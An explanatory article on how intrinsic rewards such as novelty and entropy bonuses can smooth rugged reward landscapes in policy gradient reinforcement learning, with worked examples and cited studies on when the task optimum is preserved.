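# Intrinsic rewards that smooth a rugged task reward in reinforcement learning, and when they keep the intended optimum

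## What are extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, and what is a reward landscape?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. A designer writes a reward that measures success at a task, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more of it. Many algorithms make small changes that increase the reward, so they can stop at behaviour that no small change improves, even when very different behaviour would score much higher. One remedy is to add a second reward unrelated to the task, such as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, in the hope that the combined reward is easier to increase through small changes. The agent then no longer maximises the task reward alone, so the designer has to ask whether the best behaviour under the combined reward is still the best for the task.

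### From single rewards to the return of a policy

At each time step the environment is in some state, meaning everything about it that matters for what happens next. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could come from many places. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent gets a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action given the current state. Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the observation reveals the whole state and the next state depends only on the present state and action.

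A reward belongs to one step, while the agent's goal is a sum over many steps. The usual sum gives later rewards less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it makes reaching a goal sooner more valuable. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

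G also depends on chance, since the same policy can produce many different runs. The average of G over all those runs, J, is a property of the policy. The literature uses "return" for both. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses it only for G, the total of one run. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) calls J the return of the policy, which is more convenient when comparing policies. An action can lower the next reward and still raise the return, as when a car has to climb out of one valley to reach a deeper one.

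Rewards can also be summed over a fixed number of steps or averaged per step over the long run, and the choice can change which policy is best. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses an environment where the agent picks one of two permanent modes at the start and earns a bonus for rarely seen observations. If the bonuses are summed over any fixed horizon of 64 steps or more, every best policy picks the same mode. If they are averaged over an endless run, all policies tie at zero because the bonus shrinks as observations become familiar.

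### Policy gradient learning

A policy that an algorithm can improve gradually needs adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. A neural network may have millions. Bolland and colleagues use an example with two, few enough to draw. A car moves in a valley with two floors, at positions −3 and 3, and a peak between them. It starts at rest on the higher floor, at −3. Its reward at each step is proportional to the depth of the valley at its position, so the floor at 3 gives more reward. The policy's two parameters are K and σ. It draws its action, a push on the car, from a bell curve centred on K × (x − 3), where x is the car's position, with a spread set by σ.

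Policy gradient methods improve such a policy by repeating four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each action the agent took, compute the change in θ that would make that action more probable in that state.
3. Multiply these changes by the run's discounted total G, and average over the runs.
4. Move θ a small distance in the resulting direction.

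The quantity that steps 2 and 3 estimate is the gradient of the return, the direction in which J rises fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Here π(a | s; θ) is the probability of action a in state s, E is the average over runs, and ∇ is the vector of derivatives with respect to the parameters. Statisticians call ∇ log π the score function. J is a sum over possible runs of each run's probability p times its total G, and only p depends on θ. Since ∇p = p ∇ log p, the gradient is the average of G ∇ log p, which we can estimate from sampled runs. Log p is a sum over the steps of the run, and the terms for the environment's transitions do not contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient and nobody has to differentiate through the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason the method works with physical robots and black-box simulators.

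In the valley, take K = −0.5 and σ = 1. At the start x − 3 is −6, so the average push is 3, toward the better floor. Suppose the agent draws a push of 4. The derivative of the log probability with respect to K is (4 − 3) × (−6) = −6, so a positive total for the run makes K more negative, which strengthens future pushes at that position. If every run has a positive total, each run pushes the policy toward repeating its own actions, and the better runs prevail only because they have more weight in the average. Practical versions therefore subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the return from the current state, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The version without a baseline is the REINFORCE algorithm.

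All of this information is local. The gradient gives a direction in parameter space near the current policy, and following it does not guarantee a globally optimal policy (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026).

### The landscape

The reward landscape is the return J as a function of the policy's parameters. With one parameter it is a curve, and with two it is a surface whose height is J. Policy gradient learning moves uphill on this landscape. The global optimum is the highest point. A point is a local optimum if no small step improves on it. The gradient is zero at stationary points, which include smooth peaks, the bottoms of basins, saddles and flat regions. An algorithm that moves only along the gradient stays at any stationary point it reaches.

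The return in the valley has a global optimum of 71.8 and a second, lower peak of 62.2. A learner that starts on the slopes of the lower peak and takes small steps ends 9.6 below the optimum, a shortfall of about 13 per cent. A landscape is rugged if it has many such peaks, or cliffs and flat regions that stop or misdirect the learner.

The shape of the landscape depends on the policy class as much as on the reward. Replacing the two-parameter controller with a neural network would leave the task unchanged, but it would make other policies available and change which policies are neighbours in parameter space. A policy that is a local optimum in one class can therefore be one that small changes still improve in another. The best possible policy may also lie outside the class, so the intended optimum is the policy with the highest task return among those the agent can represent.

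### Two kinds of reward

The extrinsic reward defines the task the designer wants done. An intrinsic reward is independent of the task and can be computed from the agent's own observations, actions or learning. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2018), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, distinguish the two by the information each may use. An extrinsic reward may use any variable, including facts about the world that the agent's sensors do not register, while an intrinsic reward may use only the signals of the agent's sensors, motors and controller. This criterion does not separate the two in one of their experiments, where the controller reads the full state of a simulated cart and pole, so the task reward needs no outside information either. Zahedi et al. call the separation artificial in that case, and the only remaining difference is that the intrinsic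 reward is independent of the task.

The main intrinsic signals in the literature are these:

- A count bonus pays more for states the agent has seldom visited, for example 1/√N(s) for a state s with N(s) visits.
- A prediction-error bonus pays the error of a learned model that forecasts the next state.
- Random network distillation pays the error of a network that learns to imitate a second network with fixed random weights; the error is low on states that resemble familiar ones.
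- Action entropy pays −log π(a | s; θ), and is highest for a policy that spreads its choices evenly over the actions.
- State-visitation entropy pays minus the logarithm of how often the policy visits the current state, and is highest for a policy that visits all states equally.
- Empowerment measures how much influence the agent's actions can have on a future observation.
- Predictive information measures how much the past of the sensor stream reveals about its future; it is high when readings vary widely and yet follow predictably from earlier ones.

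Unlike an ordinary reward function, some of these signals change during training. Counts and prediction errors depend on what the agent has already seen, so the same behaviour usually earns less reward later in training. The two entropy bonuses depend on the current policy, so the reward for a given action in a given state changes whenever θ does. As a result, some of these signals also change the reward landscape during training.

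The usual way to combine the two kinds is a weighted sum. At each step the agent receives rₑₓₜ + λ rᵢₙₜ, and the learning objective, the quantity the algorithm actually maximises, becomes

L(θ) = J(θ) + λ Jᵢₙₜ(θ)

where J is the extrinsic return, Jᵢₙₜ the intrinsic return, and λ ≥ 0 a weight the designer picks. A value of λ means little without the scales of the two rewards: if the designer restates the task reward in units ten times smaller, the same λ has ten times less effect. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer another reading of the sum, as a way of maximising extrinsic return subject to a minimum amount of exploration. They also warn that a bonus which never fades can bias the trained policy away from the optimal one.

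### What "keeping the optimum" can mean

Whether such a bias is present depends on what counts as the same optimum, and researchers use several standards. All of them compare the best policy under the learning objective with the best policy under the task reward, not the policy that a particular training run produces.

The standards differ even in a one-step task with three actions. Suppose actions A, B and C earn extrinsic rewards of 10, 6 and 5 and weighted intrinsic bonuses of 2, 1 and 3, for totals of 12, 7 and 8.

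By the most common standard, the learning objective keeps the optimum if it has the same set of optimal policies as the task. It does here, since A is the only best choice under both. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) set this standard for reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning.

Suppose the agent's policy class cannot produce A. The intended optimum is then B, but the learning objective is highest at C. The same policy is still best overall under both rewards, but the best policy this agent can produce is different under each. The second comparison is the relevant one for a learner with a limited network, and a theorem about the set of all optimal policies is not enough by itself to establish that the best achievable policy is the same under both rewards.

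A weaker standard allows a small loss. Choosing C over B loses 1 unit of extrinsic reward, so the objective passes if the designer can tolerate a loss of ε = 1. Bolland and colleagues call such an objective ε-coherent. The standard suits practice, where hardly anyone needs the exact optimum, but it becomes less informative as ε grows. In their valley, ε = 1 admits policies with a return of at least 70.8. With ε = 10, the lower peak at 62.2 would also pass, so an objective would count as having kept the optimum even if its best policy was the trap the designer wanted to avoid. A claim of ε-coherence therefore needs to state both ε and the gap between the good and bad peaks.

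Preserving the whole ranking of policies is a stronger condition than any of these. If every pair of policies stays in the same order, the best policy in every class stays the best, and the loss is zero. Preserving the order of the three actions is not enough, because policies can randomise. Bonuses of 0, 3 and 0 would give A, B and C totals of 10, 9 and 5, which keeps their order. But a policy that chooses between A and C by coin toss averages 7.5 with or without the bonuses, which is more than B's task reward of 6 but less than B's new total of 9.

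Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank all policies the same way only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other. The first multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second shifts reward among the possible next states while keeping the average reward for each state and action the same. The third is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) for some function Φ of the state.

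For a fixed task, an added reward can keep the best policies while changing how the others rank. This gap disappears if the added reward must leave the set of optimal policies unchanged for every task reward and every environment with the same possible transitions. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that, provided those environments include ones where the agent can choose among the possible next states, such a reward must have the same discounted total along every endless run from a given starting state. It therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. An intrinsic bonus for novelty or entropy gives some policies more reward than others by design, so it cannot preserve the optimal policies across all those tasks and environments. It can still keep the optimum of a particular task, exactly or to within some ε.

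## Why does policy gradient learning get stuck on some task rewards?

The valley's second peak can trap a learner. A learner's return may also stop rising because the reward surface is flat, because it is too jagged to have a usable gradient, or because the learner's updates keep overshooting an edge. The training curve can look the same in each case, but an added reward helps with some of these problems and does little for others.

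### The linear problem behind the landscape

Part of the difficulty comes from how we represent policies. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses a task with two states, left and right, and two actions, "go left" and "go right". The reward is −2 for changing sides, −1 for staying on the left, and 0 for staying on the right. The discount factor is 0.8, and each run starts on the left with probability 0.6. Always going right gives a return of −1.2, the best possible, and always going left gives −5.4.

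The usual description of a policy lists its action probabilities. Another lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps:

η(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return is linear in these visitation frequencies, since J = Σ r(s, a) η(s, a) / (1 − γ). Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, spell out which frequencies are possible when there are finitely many states and the agent observes them fully. They must be non-negative and satisfy one balance equation per state:

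Σₐ η(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) η(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. The constraints hold because every visit to a state is either a start there or an arrival from a previous state. They are linear too, so the possible frequencies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A linear function on such a set has no local maximum below its best value, because it rises steadily along the line from any lower point to the best one.

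Dividing η(s, a) by its total over the actions in state s gives the action probabilities. Müller and Montúfar use this to prove that any policy can be changed continuously into an optimal one without the return ever falling. In the two-state task, the midpoint between the frequencies of "always left" and "always right" has a return of −3.3, exactly halfway between the returns of those two policies. The policy with these midpoint frequencies goes right with probability 0.12 when on the left and 0.92 when on the right. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives a policy that goes left or right with equal probability in both states. That agent keeps incurring the penalty for changing sides, and its return is −6.3, worse than either of the policies it averages.

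A policy gradient learner may not follow the path to the optimum. DeWeese and Qu note that policy gradient methods reach the optimum in this setting if the starting states are varied enough. Suppose instead that every run starts on the left and the agent always goes left. It never visits the right, so changing its behaviour there doesn't affect the return. On the path to the optimum, the probability of staying on the right first rises above 0.75, and only then does the agent start going there. The gradient is zero along the first part. Going right once and then coming back gives −6.8, against −5 for staying, so a novelty bonus for reaching the right would make the trip worthwhile if its discounted value were more than 1.8.

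With a neural network, the map from parameters to frequencies is itself highly non-convex, so training searches for a local optimum whatever the reward. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training can therefore handle objectives that are nonlinear in the frequencies, including exploration objectives, about as well as ordinary rewards. They reason that the algorithms use only a local linear approximation of the objective in either case. This does not show that the two kinds of objective have equally many poor local optima.

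### Policies that cannot tell situations apart

Now suppose the agent cannot observe which side it is on. Its policy has one parameter, the probability θ of going right, and the return works out to

J(θ) = −5.4 − 7.8θ + 12θ²

The return falls from −5.4 at θ = 0 to −6.67 at θ = 0.325, then climbs to −1.2 at θ = 1. A learner that starts below 0.325 goes to θ = 0 and stays there. θ = 0 is a true local optimum because the slope there is −7.8, and more data would only make the estimate of that slope more accurate.

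DeWeese and Qu attribute the problem to which runs affect the gradient. If θ rises from 0 to a tiny value ε, runs with one "go right" have probability of order ε. Runs with two have probability of order ε², so they don't contribute to the derivative at θ = 0. The gradient therefore compares "always left" only with going right once and then reverting. But the advantage of the right side comes from staying there, which takes at least two "go right" actions in a row.

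The trap also has a geometric explanation. An agent that must act the same way in both states can only produce frequencies that satisfy

η(left, go left) · η(right, go right) = η(left, go right) · η(right, go left)

This equation describes a curved surface inside the polytope. The midpoint with a return of −3.3 is not on that surface, and a linear function can have several peaks on a curved surface.

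Müller and Montúfar bound how many critical points this can create for memoryless policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone. For an agent with two actions and no information about the state, the number of critical points strictly between θ = 0 and θ = 1 is at most the number of states, |S|. Including the two endpoints raises the maximum to |S| + 2. The result assumes generic rewards, transitions and starting probabilities, which excludes special cases such as a constant reward. The two-state task has three critical points, at 0, 0.325 and 1, against a bound of four. In their three-state example, the return has two interior critical points for some starting states and a strict local maximum at each end for another.

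They also bound the number of critical points for agents with partial information, provided the matrix of observation probabilities is invertible. This bound contains factors of the form d − 1, where d is the number of states that enter the constraints for a given observation. Under full observation, every d is 1 and these factors are zero, so only deterministic policies can be critical points. All these bounds count low points and saddles as well as peaks, and they don't limit how far a bad peak can lie below the best one. A blind agent in a thousand-state task may have as many as 1,002 critical points or only a single peak.

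Recent work removes some of these traps without changing the reward. In DeWeese and Qu's method, the agent draws a deterministic policy from the current mixture and follows it for k steps before drawing again. In the two-state task, going right for four steps from the left and then reverting gives −2 − 6 × 0.8⁴ ≈ −4.46, which is better than −5, so going right is now favoured. They prove that the method's shortfall from the best deterministic policy in the class shrinks exponentially with k. In *Policy Gradient with Tree Search*, Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025) add a search m steps ahead to the policy update and prove that deeper search steadily shrinks the set of undesirable stationary points, even when the agent updates its policy only in states it visits.

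An intrinsic reward is therefore one of several remedies for this kind of trap. The k-step guarantee does not cover every case under partial observation, because the best memoryless policy may need to randomise. In those cases, even the best deterministic policy falls short of the intended optimum.

### Chaotic dynamics

The return in these examples is a smooth function of the policy. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that in some continuous control tasks the return may have no gradient at all. If a parameter of a deterministic policy changes by a small amount δ in a chaotic system, the old and new trajectories separate exponentially, with a gap of about δe^(λt) after t steps, where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent.

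Discounting works against this growth. A difference in reward at step t has weight γᵗ, so its contribution to the return is of order δ(γe^λ)ᵗ. If λ is below −log γ, the contributions shrink over time, and the total change in return is at most proportional to δ. If λ is above −log γ, they grow until the gap is as wide as the state space allows, at around step T = log(1/δ)/λ. After that the two runs may have little in common, and the rest of the return can differ by an amount of order

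γ^T = δ^p, with p = −log γ / λ

When p is below 1, the change in return divided by δ can grow without limit as δ shrinks, and then the derivative does not exist. Suppose the gap doubles at every step, so that λ is about 0.69. Ignoring constants, changing a parameter by one millionth can shift the return by about 12 per cent of its possible range when γ = 0.9, and by about 82 per cent when γ = 0.99. Raising the discount factor γ to make the agent more far-sighted therefore also makes the landscape rougher.

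The theorem limits how rough the return can be, and not every chaotic task reaches that limit. For example, a constant reward gives a flat landscape under any dynamics. Wang and colleagues construct a simple system that does reach the limit. The result also depends on runs that never end, since the return is differentiable when the horizon is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. Their experiments add up rewards over the first 1,000 steps, so they measure extreme steepness at very fine scales rather than non-differentiability. The difference hardly matters for a learner making updates of ordinary size.

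p can be estimated by sampling parameters around a policy with spread σ and measuring how quickly the variance of the return shrinks as σ does. On a smooth landscape, the slope of a log-log plot is close to 2. The measured slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link arm, the estimate of p was about 0.43 with γ = 0.9. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the return along the estimated gradient was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8, irregular at 0.9 and completely jagged at 0.99.

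*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) plots the landscapes of a single pendulum and a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first. Both are controlled by deterministic neural networks. The landscape is smooth for the single pendulum and fractal for the double pendulum. The paper also cites a theorem that a continuous function of one variable with no derivative anywhere on an interval has local maxima arbitrarily close to every point in that interval.

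These local optima come from the dynamics, so full observation does not remove them. An intrinsic reward may not remove them either. If it varies smoothly with states and actions, its return is subject to the same limit p, because the agent collects it along the same diverging trajectories. Random noise in the agent's actions can smooth the landscape by averaging over nearby behaviour.

### Cliffs along the gradient

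A gradient can also point uphill but be useful only for a very short step. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted the return around trained policies in 27 standard environments, including simulated robots and Atari games. They moved the network's parameters in random directions and along a policy gradient estimated from a million environment steps. They often found "cliffs" along the gradient, where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. Cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every environment.

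To check that the cliffs were not just artefacts of plotting, they selected 12 checkpoints facing a cliff and 12 that were not. From each, they ran a few updates with A2C, a plain policy gradient method with a learned baseline, and with PPO, which clips its updates to limit how far the policy moves. They tested both under eight combinations of learning rate and batch size. A2C's return fell by 0.3 to 8.5 per cent at the cliff checkpoints under all eight settings, and rose at the others under seven of the eight. PPO's average change never exceeded 0.4 per cent in either direction at either kind of checkpoint.

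The experiment is good evidence that cliffs can hurt A2C, but weaker evidence that PPO copes well with them, since PPO hardly improved at the ordinary checkpoints either. Sullivan and colleagues also raised the learning rate and batch size to make sure updates reached the edge, so the results do not show how often this happens in normal training.

*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) offers a likely explanation for why cliffs appear along the gradient and not in random directions. In experiments on 12 control tasks, a few directions in parameter space had far higher curvature than the rest and contained a large share of the gradient. For PPO, the 100 most curved directions made up about 2 per cent of the dimensions but held a much larger share of the gradient. The slope changes quickly along a highly curved direction, so the slope at the starting point is a good guide only over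 a short distance. The experiments measured the curvature of the loss that the algorithm optimises, so the link to the return is an inference.

A learner at a cliff needs shorter or better-controlled steps. An added reward might move the cliff, but it does not keep the learner from stepping beyond the region where the gradient is accurate.

### Flat regions

In a corridor of 20 steps, suppose the agent goes forward with probability p at each step, any other action ends the run, and the only reward is 1 at the far end. The expected return without discounting is p²⁰, which rises steadily from p = 0 to p = 1, so there is no inferior peak where learning could get stuck. At p = 0.5, however, the agent succeeds about once in a million runs, and a batch of 10,000 runs contains no success about 99 per cent of the time. In such a batch, every total G in the gradient formula is zero, so the estimated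 gradient is zero too.

More data would help in the corridor, unlike in the blind two-state task, because the true slope at p = 0.5 is positive, about 0.00004, and enough runs would reveal it. An intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar positions gives different totals to corridor runs that the task reward scores equally, so even a small one can indicate a direction. In the blind task, the intrinsic reward has to outweigh a real slope in the wrong direction.

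The plots by Sullivan and colleagues show flat regions in Atari games with sparse rewards. A large area of zero reward surrounds the agent trained on Private Eye, and a much higher peak lies far away. The plot for Pitfall! is mostly flat, with several deep pits. The parts of these surfaces that are not flat tend to be very noisy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard deviation of the score averaged about 560 per cent of its mean, compared with 16 per cent in Pong. Each plot is a two-dimensional slice through a space with thousands of dimensions, so a region that looks flat may still have an upward direction outside the slice.

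Some regions are almost flat even for a learner that knows the exact gradient. Suppose an agent reads T random bits one at a time and must report at the end whether the number of ones is odd. It writes down one bit after each input and can see only the current input and the last bit it wrote. If step t updates the running answer correctly with probability ½ + aₜ, the probability of a correct final answer is

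½ + 2^(T−1) · a₁a₂…a_T

The derivative with respect to any one aₜ contains the product of all the others. If each of 20 steps is right 60 per cent of the time, the probability that the final answer is right exceeds one half by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Improving one step makes almost no difference while the others are close to chance.

Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign*, analyse a family of tasks that includes this one as a simple model of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model earns reward when an automatic check accepts its final answer. Their agents use lookup tables with a narrow view of the input, so they too are restricted policies. Rubin and Ringel still prove that, for a wide class of these tasks, the return has no suboptimal local maxima if each time step has its own table and the inputs are uncorrelated.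 A run then uses each table entry at most once, so the return is linear in that entry when the others are fixed. Sharing one table across time steps breaks this linearity, much as using one θ in both states produced the θ² term in the blind task. With shared tables or correlated inputs, Rubin and Ringel do find suboptimal local maxima.

Standard optimisation failed even where the proof rules out traps, and even with exact updates, which have no sampling noise. The learner could not drift across large sets of policies with equal reward. A random search over deterministic policies solved the same tasks. Randomly resetting parts of the policy also got the learner moving, as did a strong bonus for action entropy. Small transformers trained from scratch failed with a weak or moderate entropy bonus, but often learned the task perfectly with a strong one and a curriculum of increasing difficulty.

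These are toy problems, and the proof covers lookup tables, not transformers. Still, they cast doubt on practitioners' common diagnosis that a stalled language-model run is trapped in a local optimum. Local optima can exist when the policy observes only part of the state, but they don't have to. When an entropy bonus restarts learning, it may have kept the policy moving across a plateau rather than removed a local optimum.

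## How can an added reward remove local optima, and what does that cost?

A bonus removes a local optimum of the extrinsic return if it rises faster than the return falls in some direction away from that optimum, and keeps doing so until the learner has crossed the region of low return. But the bonus also slopes near the best policy, and that slope can push the learner away from it.

### A one-parameter example

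Suppose a policy has a single parameter x and an extrinsic return of

J(x) = −x²/10 + cos 2x

The best policy is x = 0, where J = 1. The cosine adds ripples that give J seven peaks in total. The two peaks nearest the best one are at about x = ±2.99, where J is only 0.06. A trough at x = 1.65 separates 0 from 2.99, so a learner that starts at x = 2 climbs to 2.99 and stops.

We can add an intrinsic return of −2x² to J. The second derivative of J is −0.2 − 4 cos 2x, which reaches +3.8 in the troughs. This term adds −4 everywhere, so the second derivative of the sum is never above −0.2. The sum is therefore concave, which means its slope falls from left to right and crosses zero only once. Both terms peak at 0, so the sum does too, and the learner that started at 2 reaches the best policy.

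Suppose instead that the bonus is −2(x − 1)². It has the same curvature, so the sum is concave again. But at x = 0, J has zero slope and the bonus has a slope of 4, so the sum peaks further right, at about x = 0.535, where the two slopes cancel. The learner avoids the local optimum at x = 2.99 but ends with a return of 0.45, less than half of the best return of 1.

The slope of J at 0.535 is −1.86, so if the designer then removes the bonus, ascent on J alone returns to 0. This works because 0.535 and 0 are on the same side of the trough at 1.65. With a bonus centred at 2, the sum peaks at 2.38, on the other side of the trough, and ascent on J from there leads to 2.99. A temporary bonus only has to bring the learner to the same side of the trough as the intended optimum, which is one reason to fade the bonus during training.

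The added term therefore needs enough curvature to smooth the task reward, and its peak must coincide with the task optimum to preserve it. A function can have a single peak without being concave, so a bonus of −0.34x² is already enough to leave one peak. If the bonus is centred at 1 instead of 0, it needs a weight of about 0.62 to remove the same local optima, and the remaining peak is then at 0.23, where J is 0.89. Any additional weight moves the peak further from 0.

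### Coherence and pseudoconcavity

Bolland and colleagues state the two requirements as criteria for a learning objective L. Let θ* be the parameters that maximize the extrinsic return J, and θ† those that maximize L.

- L is ε-coherent if J(θ*) − J(θ†) ≤ ε.
- L is pseudoconcave if exactly one point has a zero gradient, and that point is the global maximum of L.

If both hold, gradient ascent with suitable step sizes and accurate enough gradient estimates ends at a policy within ε of the best. In the one-parameter example, every sum with a single peak is pseudoconcave. The bonus centred at 0 gives coherence with ε = 0, while the bonus −2(x − 1)² gives coherence only for ε of about 0.55 or more.

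The usual definition of pseudoconcavity, which Bolland and colleagues simplify, allows many maxima as long as they are equally high. The simplification matters for neural networks because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the policy, so the best parameters are almost never unique. For such policies, the useful requirement is that every stationary point be a global maximum.

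More weight on the bonus can never improve coherence. Suppose θ₁ is best with weight λ₁ and θ₂ is best with a larger weight λ₂. Then

J(θ₁) + λ₁Jᵢₙₜ(θ₁) ≥ J(θ₂) + λ₁Jᵢₙₜ(θ₂)

J(θ₂) + λ₂Jᵢₙₜ(θ₂) ≥ J(θ₁) + λ₂Jᵢₙₜ(θ₁)

Adding the two lines gives Jᵢₙₜ(θ₂) ≥ Jᵢₙₜ(θ₁), and the first line then gives J(θ₁) ≥ J(θ₂). So the extrinsic return at the maximum of the learning objective L stays the same or falls as the weight rises. A larger weight therefore helps only if it removes local optima. If the intrinsic return has several peaks, a large weight adds those peaks to L.

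No novelty or entropy bonus can keep the optimal policies in every task, so the designer has to fit the bonus to the task or accept some loss.

### The car in the valley

Bolland and colleagues tested the trade-off on their valley car. They mapped the learning objective over the policy's two parameters, K and σ, with a bonus for either the state-visitation entropy of the car's position or action entropy. The table gives the extrinsic return of the policy at each peak of the learning objective.

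| Bonus | Weight | Highest peak | Second peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| State entropy | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| State entropy | 0.1 | 71.7 | none |
| State entropy | 1 | 68.6 | none |
| Action entropy | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Action entropy | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Action entropy | 0.5 | 64.1 | none |

A state-entropy weight of 0.1 meets both criteria with ε = 1, because it removes the trap and lowers the return by only 0.1. A weight of 1 lowers the return by 3.2. At weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the action-entropy bonus leaves two peaks. At 0.5 it leaves one, with a return of 64.1, only 1.9 higher than the trap's. A weight between 0.1 and 0.5 might also leave a single peak, but by the argument above it would lower the return by at least 2.7.

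The difference probably comes from where the two bonuses peak. This policy's action entropy depends only on σ, the spread of its pushes, so the action-entropy bonus always rewards more noise, even when the car is already on the better floor. A car that crosses the valley visits many positions, so the state-entropy bonus rewards the crossing, which the task also requires.

Bolland and colleagues estimated state entropy by simulating many runs for each pair of parameters, which took a lot of computation and, they note, would not scale to complex problems. The experiment also maps the exact shape of the objective for only one small task. It shows that a bonus can meet both criteria at once, but provides little evidence about how often a designer could find such a bonus without knowing the objective's shape.

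### How an entropy bonus connects local optima

Action entropy is much easier to compute, which helps explain why it is so common. For a policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities θ and 1 − θ, the entropy is

H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)

The slope of the entropy is log((1 − θ)/θ), which grows without limit as θ approaches 0. When θ is small enough, the entropy bonus outweighs the task reward, however strongly that reward favours the other action, so no policy that always takes the same action can be a local optimum.

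In the blind two-state task, the return is −5.4 − 7.8θ + 12θ², which has a local optimum at θ = 0 that can trap the learner. With a discount factor of 0.8, an entropy bonus of weight τ adds 5τH(θ) to this return. A small weight only moves the trap slightly to the right of 0. At τ = 0.5 the trap disappears, and the one remaining peak is at θ = 0.998, where the extrinsic return is −1.225, which is 0.025 below the best possible −1.2. Progress would still be slow, since the slope falls to 0.06 near θ = 0.12. Raising τ to 0.6 increases the minimum slope to 1.0, but it also increases the loss in extrinsic return to 0.075.

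Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found a similar effect in a 5 × 5 grid. The agent started in one corner, with a larger reward in a second corner and a smaller one in a third. They computed the gradient exactly, so sampling noise could not cause any failure. Without an entropy bonus, about 25 per cent of random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward, but none did with a bonus that faded during training.

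Near the inferior policy, they found that the gradient was negligible without the bonus and no sampled direction led upward, whereas many did once the bonus was added. They also measured the objective along the straight line in parameter space from the inferior policy to the good one. The extrinsic return dropped into a sharp valley between the two. When they added entropy and made the policy more random, the valley disappeared and the path became smooth, in some cases rising all the way to the good policy.

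In the second part of the study, on simulated walking robots, Ahmed and colleagues used no entropy bonus and set the policy's randomness directly. They drew the robot's actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread σ, then tested the trained policies without this noise. For the hopper and a two-legged walker, policies trained with σ above 0.1 reached average rewards 2 to 8 times those of policies trained with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate was also ten times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1, because the curvature of the objective fluctuated less during training.

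Without noise, one poor hopper policy looked like a local optimum because the objective curved downward in 84 per cent of sampled directions. With noise at σ = 1, almost all of that curvature was too small to detect, and the objective rose steadily along a path to a better policy.

Such a path shows that the noise removed the barrier along one line. Finding that line required already knowing the good policy, whereas a learner would have to find it from local slopes. Some other pairs of hopper and walker policies had no rising path between them even with noise. In a third robot, the half-cheetah, noise hardly changed the landscape, and all noise levels led to similar final rewards. Because these tasks have similar mechanics but respond differently to noise, it is hard to predict from a task's description whether noise will smooth its landscape.

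### Noise in the actions as averaging

Changing the noise, as in the robot experiments, is closely related to changing the reward, as in the grid experiment. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that if a Gaussian policy has separate parameters for its mean and spread, the direct gradient of the entropy changes only the spread. The task reward has to determine which way the mean moves, and the entropy bonus helps indirectly by keeping the actions noisy. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) describes an even closer link in methods that optimise a whole distribution of actions by moving samples uphill with random jitter. In these methods, the entropy weight sets the variance of the jitter.

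Action noise smooths the return by averaging over nearby behaviour, and *Policy Gradient Algorithms Implicitly Optimize by Continuation* (Bolland, Louppe and Ernst, 2023) makes this exact for the car in the valley. Without noise, the push is K × (x − 3), where x is now the car's position. If K is instead redrawn at every step from a bell curve centred on the original K with variance v, the push has the same mean as before and a variance of v(x − 3)². Adding noise of variance s² to the push is therefore equivalent to redrawing K at each step with variance s²/(x − 3)². At the start, where x − 3 = −6, noise of variance 1 in the push corresponds to a standard deviation of 1/6 in K.

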